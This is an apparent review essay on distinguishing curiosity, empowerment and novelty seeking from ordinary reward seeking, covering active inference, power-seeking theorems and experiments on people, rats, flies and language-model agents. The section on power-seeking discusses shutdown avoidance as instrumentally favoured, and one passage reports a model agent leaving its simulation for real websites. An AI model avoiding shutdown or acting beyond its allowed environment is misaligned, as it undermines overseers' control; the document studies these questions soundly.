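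Deriving rewards from preferred observations fixes the unit of reward, but someone still has to choose how strong the agent's preferences are. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that expected free energy follows from physical assumptions about how large organisms interact with the world, and that it therefore weighs exploration against reward in a canonical way. They treat preferences as probabilities and the logarithm of a probability as reward. On that scale, the difference of 110 between the prize and the tiger means that the agent treats the prize as about 10⁴⁸ times as probable as the tiger. If the rewards are divided by 100, the prize is only 3 times as probable. The choice between these scales determines how much information matters relative to reward.

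Da Costa and colleagues add that any reinforcement-learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active-inference agent with some implicit predictions and preferences. If so, behaviour that fits expected free energy is no evidence that an agent values information for its own sake, because the behaviour of an agent with an ordinary reward would fit too.

Whether there is an information term also depends on the choice of objective. *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) compares two ways to use a distribution of desired observations. An agent can maximise the average log-probability of its future observations under that distribution, which is ordinary reward maximisation and contains no information term. Or it can try to make the whole distribution of its future observations match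 the desired one. The second objective equals the first plus the entropy of the future observations, which includes the information gain.

It also includes noise, though. An agent that desired all observations equally would match that distribution by making its observations as varied as possible, so it would choose the noise room. An agent minimising the expected free energy above would choose the coin room. Cooper and Velasquez also acknowledge earlier work by Millidge and others showing that simply extending free energy into the future doesn't produce exploration. So even within this family of theories, researchers have to choose the objective that rewards information.

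The evidence that a weight of 1 works well in practice is mixed. Cooper and Velasquez compared it with weights tuned for each task, but several of those were tuned to maximise success rate rather than reward and, as expected, earned less reward. In an inspection task with eight components, a weight of 1 gave more accurate diagnoses than planning for reward alone but earned less reward (−20.60 against −17.85). In 100 random problems with two states, it came close to the best possible weight in 9% of cases when the agent looked one step ahead and in 32% when it looked three steps ahead. In a medical-diagnosis task, its advantage in accuracy fell from 7.8 percentage points with no discounting to −1.6 points with heavy discounting (g = 0.9).

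The choice between nats and bits seems less important, because Cooper and Velasquez report nearly identical rewards for any weight between 0.5 and 2. Converting the weight to bits gives 0.69, although they give the reciprocal, 1.44.

### What resists rewriting

None of these rewritings produces a reward on the present state or observation alone, since each has to add the agent's history, a guess or a final reward. *No Compromise in Solution Quality* (Zhitnikov, Sztyglic and Indelman, 2023) describes the same obstacle in robotics, where a robot's belief about its position covers a continuous range. Neither the entropy of that belief nor a common measure of its spread is the average of any reward on positions. Information gain is even further from being such an average, because it compares two successive beliefs.

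Surprise can be partly rewritten as an ordinary reward. One part of it is expected information gain, which telescopes on average if the unknown rules never change. The other part is the randomness that would remain if the agent knew the rules. This randomness is averaged over the possible rules, weighted by the agent's belief, so it passes the linearity test and amounts to an ordinary reward. An agent that maximises surprise therefore acts like a forecaster that also prefers noisy places.

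Rewards that depend on the agent's own policy are the hardest to rewrite. Suppose two levers each light their own lamp, and an agent wants its observations to match a distribution with 90% for the first lamp and 10% for the second. On a single pull, its best policy is to choose the first lever with probability 90% and the second with probability 10%. Under an ordinary reward, including one on histories, a random choice is worth the average of its options, weighted by their probabilities, so it can't be worth more than the best one. The reward in DIAYN is similar because an agent's reward for reaching a state depends on how often its other skills lead there. If an agent turned down payment to keep its choices random, no ordinary reward could explain it, though an observer would first have to rule out that the agent was choosing badly.

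## Ordinary reward seeking that looks like curiosity or empowerment

An agent with an ordinary reward may still gather information and keep its options open, because both can help it earn that reward. It may then look curious or control-seeking.

### What a toss of the coin is worth

The value of information is the most a decision-maker should pay for a piece of evidence before making a choice. The decision analyst Ronald Howard set out the idea in 1966. This value is the expected reward from choosing with the evidence, averaged over what the evidence might be, minus the expected reward from choosing without it.

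Suppose that instead of giving a reward at every step, the pay room holds two boxes, one of which contains a prize worth 1 unit. The prize is in the left box if the coin favours heads and in the right box if it favours tails. The agent picks one box and receives its contents after the last block, so it learns nothing from picking. Without evidence, it picks correctly half the time. After one toss, it can pick the box that matches the result and be right 90% of the time. An agent that cares only about the prize will therefore give up as much as 0.4 units of reward for one toss.

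If the agent can keep buying tosses, the number it buys depends on the price. It buys one at prices between about 0.06 and 0.4. Between about 0.008 and 0.06, it keeps buying until one side has come up two more times than the other, like the agent listening for the tiger.

We can distinguish this agent from one that wants information by changing the prize. The table shows the most reward each agent would give up for a single toss, assuming that the information seeker values each bit at 1 unit.

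| Situation | Reward seeker | Information seeker |
|---|---|---|
| A prize of 1 in one box | 0.4 | 0.531 |
| A prize of 2 in one box | 0.8 | 0.531 |
| A prize of 1 in both boxes | 0 | 0.531 |
| No prize | 0 | 0.531 |
| A prize of 1 in one box, but the toss is of a second coin, equally uncertain, that has nothing to do with the boxes | 0 | 0.531 |

An agent that learned in training that coins usually matter might toss the second coin out of habit, or because it suspects the coin will matter later. One toss of a useless coin is therefore weak evidence of curiosity. The evidence would be stronger if the agent kept giving up reward to toss new useless coins after many chances to learn that they never help it.

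Letting the agent look inside the box it picks would also distinguish the information seeker from the reward seeker. Either box reveals the coin's bias with certainty, so the information seeker would pick one without paying for a toss, while the reward seeker would still toss first.

These tests must make the agent give up some reward for information, even if only a little. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) explains that, by Good's theorem, free information can't make an agent that maximises expected utility worse off, because the agent can always ignore it. Without a toss, every way of picking a box succeeds half the time. With a toss, the agent can have any chance of success from 10% to 90%, depending on whether it follows the coin, ignores it or does the opposite. Almost any reward seeker would accept free information that might be useful, so accepting it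 is little evidence of what an agent wants.

Whether an agent needs a reward for information also depends on how it plans. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (van de Laar, Koudahl and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates information seeking by an active-inference agent in a simulated T-maze, a problem much like the two boxes. The agent compares fixed sequences of moves, so it rates "look at the cue, then go left" as no more likely to succeed than going left at once, and it needs some reward for information to visit the cue. An agent that can plan to go wherever the cue points would visit the cue for the food alone.

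### Exploration learned from task reward

Agents can also learn to explore from task reward alone. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained agents with no bonus for novelty, surprise or information. They expected exploration to emerge when three conditions held: the task repeats, so that early discoveries stay useful; the agent remembers earlier attempts; and training credits actions for rewards in later attempts.

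In one task, the agent chose among three slot machines, each with a fixed chance of giving a reward. In the other, it had to reach a goal on a small grid with holes, and earned a reward of 1/t for arriving after t steps. After each episode (one attempt at the task), the machines or the grid changed with probability 1/n, so they lasted n episodes on average. The agent was a 3-billion-parameter Llama language model that learned to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. It trained on records of random play, so it didn't have to explore to collect its training data.

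The table shows the total reward per task, scaled so that random play scores 0 and an agent that already knows the best strategy scores 1.

| Average episodes before the task changes | Trained agent, slot machines | Thompson sampling, slot machines | Trained agent, grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.050 |

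The agent's score also depended on how much of its record it could read. With the slot machines, it still scored 0.547 when it could read only the last 64 tokens, but it did no better than chance with 32. On the grid, where episodes are longer, cutting the record from 1,024 tokens to 256 lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.120.

These results fit the idea that the agent explores because information is useful, but they don't measure exploration directly. If the machines change after every episode, or the agent forgets what it finds, nothing it learns can help it later, so an agent that kept exploring would score no better than one that had stopped. Rentschler and Roberts also recorded where the agent went on one grid over ten trials. In the first three episodes it spent 85% of its steps on the starting square and the one next to it, and it reached more distant squares only later. In some trials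 the agent never found the goal, and in others it found the goal early by luck and stopped exploring.

The third condition mattered less than expected. When training ignored rewards from later episodes, performance on the slot machines hardly changed, while the grid score fell from 0.670 to 0.408. An agent trained this way on the slot machines estimates only the reward from its next choice, so it has no reason to give up any of that reward for information.

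Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the agent explores anyway because its reward estimates vary. If the network always returned each machine's average reward, the agent would keep choosing the same machine. A transformer's estimates may instead shift with the details of its long input, almost as if they were random draws from the plausible rewards. Choosing the machine with the highest draw would amount to Thompson sampling, so they call the effect pseudo-Thompson sampling. In repeated trials with the same machines, the agent's early choices varied widely and its later ones much less, as this explanation predicts. But each trial began with a different record of random play, so the agent may simply have favoured whichever machine did well in that record. Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof of the mechanism.

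If they are right, exploration in this case is a side effect of uncertain estimates, not a goal or a means to one. An even simpler rule can have a similar effect without estimating what each option is worth. Suppose one machine pays 90% of the time and another 10%, and an agent stays with a machine after a payment and switches after a miss. It will try both machines, spend 90% of its time on the better one, and earn 0.82 per pull, compared with 0.5 for random play.

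Selling tosses in the two-box problem would help distinguish these agents. A Thompson sampler draws one location for the prize and acts as if it were certain, so it won't pay for a toss. A reward seeker that plans ahead will pay if the toss can improve its choice, and an information seeker will pay even if the toss can't. Paying for evidence that brings no immediate reward is therefore a better sign that an agent wants information, whether for its own sake or to earn reward later, than trying unfamiliar options is.

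### Optimistic expectations

A reward seeker can also look curious because it is wrong about the world. In the original building, the pay room gives 1 unit of reward per step. An agent that expects 2 units per step in any room it hasn't visited will spend one block in each of the other rooms, find no reward, and settle in the pay room. An agent that knew the other rooms gave no reward, but received a novelty bonus of 2 units per step on its first visit to each, would make the same choices.

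Engineers often build in this optimism on purpose. Upper-confidence-bound methods, for example, choose the option whose highest plausible reward is greatest, which favours options the agent has rarely tried. An observer who assumes that such an agent has accurate expectations will wrongly infer a reward for novelty. Da Costa and colleagues avoid choosing between optimism and a reward for novelty by treating preferences as part of an agent's model, so that every difference in behaviour becomes a difference in models. But the observer still can't tell from this whether new evidence would change the behaviour.

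One way to test whether an agent enters a new room because it expects reward there or because it wants to visit new places is to let it see through a window that the room contains no reward. Only an agent that wants to visit new places would still have a reason to enter.

The time remaining also helps distinguish reward seeking from curiosity, even if the agent's expectations are reasonable. Suppose an unvisited room might give 10 units of reward per step. With ten blocks left, a reward seeker should try the room if the chance of that reward is above about 1.1%, because it could collect the reward for all ten blocks and would lose only one block's usual reward if it were wrong. With one block left, the chance must be above 10%. An agent that explores less as the end approaches is therefore behaving like a reward seeker, since one that wanted information for its own sake would value it just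 as much in the last block.

### Why many rewards favour keeping options open

Control can also be a means to ordinary reward. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

The argument works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose an agent must make a permanent choice between two doors. The left door leads to one lamp and the right door leads to four. The agent can keep any lamp it reaches lit forever, and its reward depends only on which lamp is lit. If the left lamp has the highest reward, the left door is best. But swapping that reward with the reward for any lamp on the right makes the right door best. Of the 120 ways to assign five different rewards to the five lamps, the left door is best in 24 and the right door in 96.

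The theorem applies when the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, once the states are relabelled. If the agent can't reach either set of states in any other way, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown is often a single state that the agent can't leave, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it. In Pac-Man, for example, most possible rewards favour staying alive, though few resemble the game's score. Turner and colleagues point out that avoiding death in Atari games also helps a curious agent.

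This makes it hard to recognise an empowerment seeker from its choice of door. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that an agent is equally likely to be an empowerment seeker or an ordinary reward seeker, and that every arrangement of the ordinary agent's rewards is equally likely. The empowerment seeker always chooses the right door, and the ordinary agent chooses it 80% of the time. Seeing the agent go right raises the probability that it is an empowerment seeker from 50% to only 56%. With 16 lamps on the right, the probability would rise to only 52%.

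The agent's behaviour behind the door is more informative. An ordinary agent lights its favourite lamp and leaves it on. Removing the levers for the other three lamps would not change its reward, but would reduce its empowerment from 2 bits to zero. If the ordinary agent already knew which lamp it wanted, only an empowerment seeker would give up something to keep those levers. But if one lamp, chosen at random, would give 1 unit of reward and the agent would find out which in time to light it, keeping all four levers instead of one would raise an ordinary agent's expected reward by 0.75 units.

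### How POWER differs from channel capacity

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power, which they write in capitals, as its average ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − g)/g) × average over r of [V(s; r) − r(s)]

Here r is a reward function drawn from some distribution, V(s; r) is the total discounted reward that an agent in state s can expect if it acts optimally for r, and g is the discount factor. Subtracting r(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result finite as g approaches 1.

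If each lamp's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, POWER is the highest reward averaged over all random draws.

| Lamps the agent can choose from | POWER | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 4 |

Both measures rank the rooms in the same order, but they can rank gambles differently. Suppose an agent can choose either a room with four lamps or a gamble with an even chance of a room with one lamp or a room with 16. The average empowerment is 2 bits for both options, but the average POWER is 0.72 for the gamble and 0.8 for the sure option.

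POWER also depends on the chosen distribution of rewards. If every reward in the distribution favours a dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. Empowerment doesn't require a distribution of rewards, but it requires a fixed horizon. Turner and colleagues show that in some environments empowerment keeps changing as the horizon alternates between odd and even numbers of steps. They also give an example of two states with equal empowerment at every horizon, although only one lets the agent choose an earlier and a later outcome independently. They concede that measuring the capacity between actions and whole trajectories might fix this.

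### Limits of the power-seeking theorems

The theorem assumes the agent can see the whole state and behaves optimally in a world with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained agents are rarely optimal and that most real tasks are only partly observable. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, relaxes the optimality requirement and covers a wide range of decision procedures, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

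Even an optimal agent doesn't always seek POWER. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action gives access to three final states and another leads directly to two of them. The first action gives more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the best choice only if the agent prefers the state that the second action can't reach, and the probability of that preference is 1/3. Otherwise, the second action gets the agent to its preferred state sooner.

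"Most reward functions" also means most ways of rearranging the same rewards among states, counted equally. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent maximises its own reward, not the rearranged versions. Someone who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her did not come close to having the opposite preference. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If we accept this, replacing shutdown with Dreamland is an easy remedy for shutdown avoidance. If we instead reply that an agent would value all these similar states alike, then we can learn little about shutdown from counting states either.

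The same objection applies to the observer at the two doors. The 80% figure assumes that the agent is equally likely to prefer each lamp. If the observer knows that designers or evolution gave the agent a reason to want the left lamp, the figure could be much lower.

Tarsney reaches a more favourable conclusion in a more general setting, where an agent can have any utility function over final outcomes. An agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer a new situation that adds options without removing any. But Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations in a way that predicts such an agent's choices.

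The proof compares two kinds of control, which we can illustrate with four lamps, only one of which will light. One device lets the agent rule out a lamp, leaving the other three equally likely to light. A second device lets it raise one lamp's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. If the agent values one lamp at 0 and the others at 1, its expected value is 1 with the first device and 5/6 with the second. If it values one lamp at 1 and the others at 0, its expected value is 1/3 with the first and 1/2 with the second. Predicting which device an agent will choose therefore requires some knowledge of its goals.

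An empowerment seeker would always choose the first device, because its capacity is 0.415 bits and the second's is 0.208. An observer could learn more from offering an agent this choice than from offering it two doors, one of which plainly has more options.

### Empowerment measured in language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured how much control language models have when they act as agents. Their measure, effective empowerment, is the mutual information between an agent's action and a later state, given how the agent actually chooses its actions. Channel capacity instead uses the action probabilities that maximize this information. An agent in the lever room that always pulled the third lever would have zero effective empowerment, even though the capacity is 2 bits.

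The EELMA method converts text into lists of numbers, then trains networks to recognise which later observation belongs with the present one, with and without the action as an input. The difference between the two scores estimates how much knowing the action helps predict later observations. In small text-based games, the estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with values calculated directly.

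In grid puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi, agents with higher effective empowerment tended to earn more reward. Removing the instruction to reason before acting cut effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid puzzles and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. In WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four sites. These comparisons covered only four models, including GPT-4o and o3, so they rest on few independent cases. Across all the sites, the correlation was 0.39.

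The exceptions help explain what the measure captures. On the shopping site, empowerment had no clear relationship with task success, perhaps because success depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. On the forum site, a Qwen model scored high on empowerment but did badly at its tasks, because 40% of its runs left the simulation for real websites. In τ-bench, a customer-service test, larger models had more empowerment on airline tasks. Smaller models had more on retail tasks, where all the models usually failed and the smaller ones made up invalid commands that produced many different error messages.

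None of this shows that the models sought control. Song and colleagues gave them many different goals, and a competent agent whose goal changes between runs will take different actions and end up in different places. Its effective empowerment will be high even if it pursues only the current task.

The same applies to their test of logging in. They removed automatic access to a shop's administration pages, so that agents had to find a username and password. GPT-4o with a one-step memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing a valid password had an estimated empowerment of 0.154 bits, compared with −0.112 for an invalid one. (True mutual information can't be negative, but the estimate can.) The estimate was correctly higher when the agent gained access to more of the site, but the agent needed that access for its task, so it had an ordinary reason to log in.

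### Mistaking surprise or control for an ordinary preference

It is just as easy to mistake curiosity or empowerment for ordinary reward seeking. A surprise seeker in the noise room looks like an agent that likes screens, but the two would behave differently if the screen showed the same eight symbols in a fixed order that the agent knew. The pictures would be the same and change about as often, but the expected surprise would fall from 3 bits per step to zero. The surprise seeker would leave for the coin room, while an agent that liked screens would stay. If the agent didn't know the order, the observer would have to wait for it to learn, because a surprise seeker would stay until the symbols became predictable.

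An empowerment seeker can similarly pass for an agent that likes the lever room. If the levers were moved to another room, an empowerment seeker would follow them, but so would an agent that liked levers. A better test is to record which lamps light up during one visit, then disconnect the levers and replay the recording. The room looks the same and the same lamps light up, but the agent no longer controls them. An agent that liked the room, the levers or the lamps would have no reason to leave. An empowerment seeker would stay only as long as it believed the levers still worked, so it might have to pull them several times before it lost interest.

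## Inferring the objective from the choices of people, rats and flies

An observer of real animals usually has a fixed record of choices and a list of rewards that might explain it, and can rarely run new tests until only one explanation is left. To choose among the rewards, psychologists and neuroscientists use a form of inverse planning that simulates, for each reward, a complete agent that learns as well as plans.

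### Fitting an agent to a record of choices

The usual procedure, much of which Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, explain for beginners, has five steps:

1. Write one agent for each candidate reward. The agents should differ in what rewards them and otherwise be as alike as possible.
2. Find the settings for each agent, such as how fast it learns, that make the recorded choices most probable.
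3. Compare the agents on choices that played no part in step 2.
4. Repeat the procedure on simulated agents whose rewards the researcher already knows, and check that it identifies them.
5. Simulate the winning agent in the same task, and check that it behaves like the real subjects in ways that didn't help it win.

Most of these agents choose by the softmax rule, which makes better actions more probable without ruling out worse ones:

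P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(a′)), summed over every available action a′

U(a) is how much the agent values action a, and β sets how reliably it picks the best one. If U is 1 unit higher for one of two actions, the agent picks that action 73% of the time when β is 1 and 99% of the time when β is 5. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random.

An agent's log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the recorded choices, each calculated from what had happened up to then. Small differences add up quickly. If one agent gives each of 100 choices a probability of 0.6 and another gives each 0.5, the first gives the whole record a probability about 83 million times as high, although it still predicts any single choice poorly. One agent can therefore fit the record far better than another without describing the subject well.

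Step 3 is needed because an agent with enough adjustable settings can fit any set of choices. Wilson and Collins give the extreme example of a model with one setting per choice, which records what the person chose. It fits those choices perfectly but cannot predict any others.

Step 4 shows whether the task can separate the candidates. In a typical version, *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities* (2025) simulated 200 people for each model, fitted every model to all of them, and tabulated which model won in each case. *The value of confidence* (2022) distinguishes the probability that an agent of type X is classified as type Y from the probability that an agent classified as type Y is really type X. An observer inferring someone's type needs the second probability. Suppose the procedure recognises every novelty seeker but also mistakes 20% of information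 seekers for novelty seekers. If the two types are equally common, someone classified as a novelty seeker has only an 83% chance of being one.

Wilson and Collins call good recovery a best-case scenario, because the simulated data come from one of the models being compared and a real mind is probably more complicated than any of them.

### People in a maze with a random region

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) used this procedure to compare four explanations of how people explore. Participants clicked through a network of pictures. Each picture was a state, and the three discs below it were the available actions.

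| Part of the network | States | Where the three actions lead |
|---|---|---|
| Path | 6 | One step closer to the goals; to a trap; and back to the same state, except in state 4, where the third action leads into the random region |
| Traps | 2 | One action leads to the start of the path and two lead to a trap |
| Random region | 50 | One action leads back to state 4 and two lead to another state in the region, chosen at random |
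| Goals | 3 | The episode ends |

Participants had to find a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the last step of the path led to the same one practically every time, with a chance of about one in 100 million of reaching either of the others. After excluding six people, the researchers analysed 57. The goal that people could reach was worth 2 francs for 21 of them, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17. Everyone had a reason to explore until they found a goal. After that, only people in the 2-franc and 3-franc groups could still hope for a better prize.

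An earlier experiment from the same laboratory shows why the random region matters. In *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021), 12 people searched a maze of ten states and a goal, with no random transitions. Someone clicking at random would have needed about 10,000 actions to find the goal for the first time, but the participants needed 118 on average. Seeking novelty explained their exploration better than seeking surprise or uncertainty did. However, people kept falling into traps near the start, so the states they had seen least were those near the goal, and seeking out rarely seen states was also a good way to find it.

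In the newer maze, novelty can lead people away from the goal. The three intrinsic rewards also behave differently in the random region:

- Surprise stays high, as in the noise room. Each random move gives about 5.6 bits, and a familiar step along the path gives none.
- Information gain fades as the agent's estimates of where each action leads settle down.
- Novelty can stay high because Modirshanechi and colleagues define it as minus the logarithm of the share of time spent in a state. Suppose someone spends half their time spread evenly over the 50 random states and half spread evenly over the path and traps. A random state is then worth 6.6 bits and each of the others 4 bits, however long this continues.

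A novelty bonus based on the number of visits, such as 1/√n, would fade in both places. The researchers expect their conclusion to hold for any measure of how infrequent a state is, but novelty persists in this example because it is measured by relative frequency.

Novelty and surprise both keep attracting an agent to the random region, but only novelty can also make a predictable step along the path rewarding.

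### What people did

Before finding a goal, participants learned to avoid the traps. From the first half of that search to the second, the share of time they spent in traps fell by about 14 percentage points, and the share in the random region rose by about the same amount. In later episodes, people whose goal was worth less took longer to return to it and spent more time in the random region. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the region, although they had nothing to gain there.

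The 2-franc group searched for about as long in the last episode as in the second, which suggests that their interest didn't fade the way an interest in information should. However, the statistical evidence for a constant search time was modest, favouring no trend by a factor of 3.7.

Getting lost probably doesn't explain much of this exploration. At the end, participants drew the connections between pictures. Each link on the way from the traps to the last state before the goal was drawn by at least 75% of them, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole route correctly.

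The behaviour of the 4-franc group is better evidence of an intrinsic reward. Someone who had found only the 2-franc goal might reasonably have searched 50 unfamiliar pictures for the other two goals even if they cared only about money. But even the 4-franc group gave up only time to explore, not money, so a weak preference for seeing new pictures would have been enough to motivate them.

### How well novelty explained the choices

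Three simulated agents estimated how much money and intrinsic reward would follow from an action and combined the two estimates, using weights that could differ between the 2-, 3- and 4-franc groups. A fourth had no intrinsic reward and explored only because it started with optimistic expectations. The other three could also start out optimistic, so optimism alone couldn't decide the comparison.

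Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted the agents to two thirds of the participants and tested them on the remaining third, rotating the groups so that everyone was tested once. Novelty was the best explanation for most people, followed by information gain. Novelty was also the best explanation in each of the three prize groups. In simulations with 60 artificial participants, about as many as in the experiment, the procedure always identified the reward that had generated the data.

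The predictions of individual choices were less impressive. With three actions available, guessing gives 33% accuracy. The novelty agent was right just over 40% of the time in the first episode and over 60% in the fifth. The researchers attribute the improvement to people's growing experience of the maze. Some of it may also come from people returning to a goal they had already found, which any agent that values money could predict. The first episode tests exploration more purely, and the agent was only slightly better than guessing in that episode.

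The researchers also compared simulated agents with people on 43 statistics, such as the share of time spent in the random region. The novelty agent came closest overall, although agents seeking surprise or information gain reproduced several of the same patterns. The researchers had already fitted the novelty agent to these people's choices, so they describe the match as confirmation after the fact rather than a prediction.

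They also say they can't be confident that the winning agent reflects the real mental process. It has 27 adjustable settings, compared with 19 for the agent without an intrinsic reward, and they suggest treating it as a summary of thousands of choices instead of a theory of how people think.

Their list also leaves out empowerment, but this probably matters little for explaining the attraction to the random region. In most states on the path, three actions lead to three different places, so one-step empowerment is 1.585 bits. In the random region, a person can only choose between going back to state 4 and moving at random, so it is 1 bit. An agent seeking one-step empowerment would therefore have a reason to stay out of the random region.

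### When reward seekers and information seekers choose alike

A simpler task makes the problem of identifying an objective easier to see. Konaka and Naoki (2023), in *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors*, modelled an animal that repeatedly chooses between two options, each of which gives a reward with some probability. They started from expected free energy but replaced its fixed weight on information with one that can change over time:

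U(a) = expected reward + cₜ × expected information gain

If cₜ is positive, the animal gives up some reward for information. If it is negative, the animal gives up reward to avoid information.

The animal assumes that the reward probabilities drift, so it becomes less certain about options it doesn't choose and always has something new to learn. If it is equally unsure about two options' hidden tendencies to give a reward, it learns most from the one whose reward probability is closest to one half. For small uncertainties, the information gain is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of reward. An option that gives a reward half the time is then 2.8 times as informative as one that does so 90% of the time.

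The table shows which option three simulated agents preferred. The information seeker placed no value on reward, and the information avoider had a weight of −10.

| Agent | Rewards 0% and 50% of the time | Rewards 50% and 100% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | 50% option | 100% option |
| Information seeker | 50% option | 50% option |
| Information avoider | Whichever it settled on early | Whichever it settled on early |

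In the first task, the reward seeker and the information seeker make the same choice for different reasons, so no amount of data on which option they prefer would separate them. In the second task, the option with more reward has less to learn about, so their choices differ immediately. The information avoider's average choices are misleading in both tasks. In the first, it settled on the left option in 505 of 1,000 simulations and on the right in 495. Averaging over the simulations would make it look as if it chose at random, although each agent kept choosing one side.

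Neither task separates information seeking from surprise seeking. An option that gives a reward half the time carries 1 bit of surprise on average, and one that always or never does carries none, so a surprise seeker would make the same choices as an information seeker. To separate the two, an experimenter could convince the subject that the probabilities are fixed and let it learn them. Only a surprise seeker would then still prefer the 50% option.

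### Negative curiosity in a rat

Konaka and Naoki then estimated cₜ from a rat's recorded choices in a task where the reward probabilities occasionally changed without warning. Their method tracks 100,000 guesses about the rat's beliefs and its current interest in information. After each choice, it gives more weight to the guesses under which that choice was likely. A second pass runs backwards through the record to refine the estimates. The method recovered the correct values from simulated animals.

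The rat's estimated weight on information was negative almost throughout, and below −0.7 for about half of the 390 choices. To check that this wasn't an artefact, Konaka and Naoki ran the same analysis on 1,000 simulated animals that neither sought nor avoided information, and an average weight as low as the rat's was rare (p < 0.01). The estimated weight tended to rise when the rat had become less sure about the options.

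They suggest that a hungry animal would sensibly prefer rewards it is more confident about. That doesn't quite follow for a single choice. If the rat either gets food or doesn't, then however hungry it is, it should care about its estimate of the chance of food but not about how sure it is of that estimate.

Habit is a simpler explanation. In this model, choosing an option makes the rat more certain about it, and leaving it alone makes the rat less certain. A preference for certainty is therefore very hard to distinguish from a tendency to repeat recent choices. Wilson and Collins include this tendency among their basic models for tasks like this one, as an agent that simply becomes more likely to choose whatever it has often chosen recently. Konaka and Naoki don't discuss this alternative, and showing that the rat's weight isn't zero doesn't rule it out.

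They considered two other explanations. In one, the weight on information is fixed and the animal's desire for reward varies. They rejected this version as unnatural because fitting it implied that a hungry rat sometimes suddenly stopped wanting food. The other is Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward. They let the randomness of its choices change over time. In the fitted model, the rat's choices became more random after the reward probabilities changed.

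Konaka and Naoki concede that likelihoods can't decide between their model and Q-learning, because each has a setting that can change on every trial to fit the choices, which is close to having one setting per choice. They prefer an information weight because it gives a reason for the rat's changes in behaviour, whereas Q-learning leaves the changes in randomness unexplained. The estimated weight is therefore best read as showing that the rat avoids information, assuming it trades reward against information in the way they model.

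### Twenty objectives in a simulated fly

One can also train an agent on each reward and see which agent behaves most like the animal, rather than fitting agents to the animal's choices. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues did this with 20 intrinsic rewards in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, the 2026 fruit-fly study. Each agent controlled a detailed simulation of a fly's body, and every tenth of a second it chose to walk forward, make one of four kinds of turn, stop or groom. It made 50 million of these decisions in arenas with obstacles and smells. None of the agents trained on data from real flies.

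The comparison came from an experiment in which nine flies walked on a floating ball in the dark while researchers recorded their brain activity. Activity in one region carried some information about which way a fly would turn 8 to 15 seconds later. The simulated flies did the same test in nine 30-minute runs, with their vision and smell switched off.

Nine of the 20 agents never turned or turned in only one direction, unlike the flies. For the others, the researchers measured turning bias, the logarithm of the ratio of right turns to left turns, which is zero when the two are equal. They also tested how well a simple classifier could predict the direction of a turn from what the animal or agent was doing 8 to 15 seconds earlier, and from its internal activity over the same period. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

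| | Turning bias: mean (standard deviation) | Predicted from movement | Predicted from internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 0.17 (1.90) | 60.5% | 66.5% |
| DIAYN | −0.37 (2.27) | 74.7% | 82.1% |
| Never Give Up | 0.38 (1.46) | 66.3% | 65.4% |
| Active Pretraining | 0.79 (0.27) | 53.4% | 51.6% |
| Learning progress | −3.78 (0.96) | 72.4% | 60.3% |
| Untrained network | −0.05 (0.34) | 52.3% | 53.9% |

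Never Give Up rewards an agent for observations that are new both within an episode and over its lifetime. Its bias comes from only six runs, because in the others the agent didn't turn both ways. Active Pretraining rewards observations unlike earlier ones. The untrained network had the same design as DIAYN's.

Average bias is a poor guide to the objective, because the untrained network, which had no objective, came closer to the flies' average than DIAYN did. The spread across individuals is more informative. One real fly turned left 140 times and right twice, and another turned left 27 times and right 543 times. DIAYN produced similar variety because each run used one of its learned skills throughout, and different skills favoured different directions.

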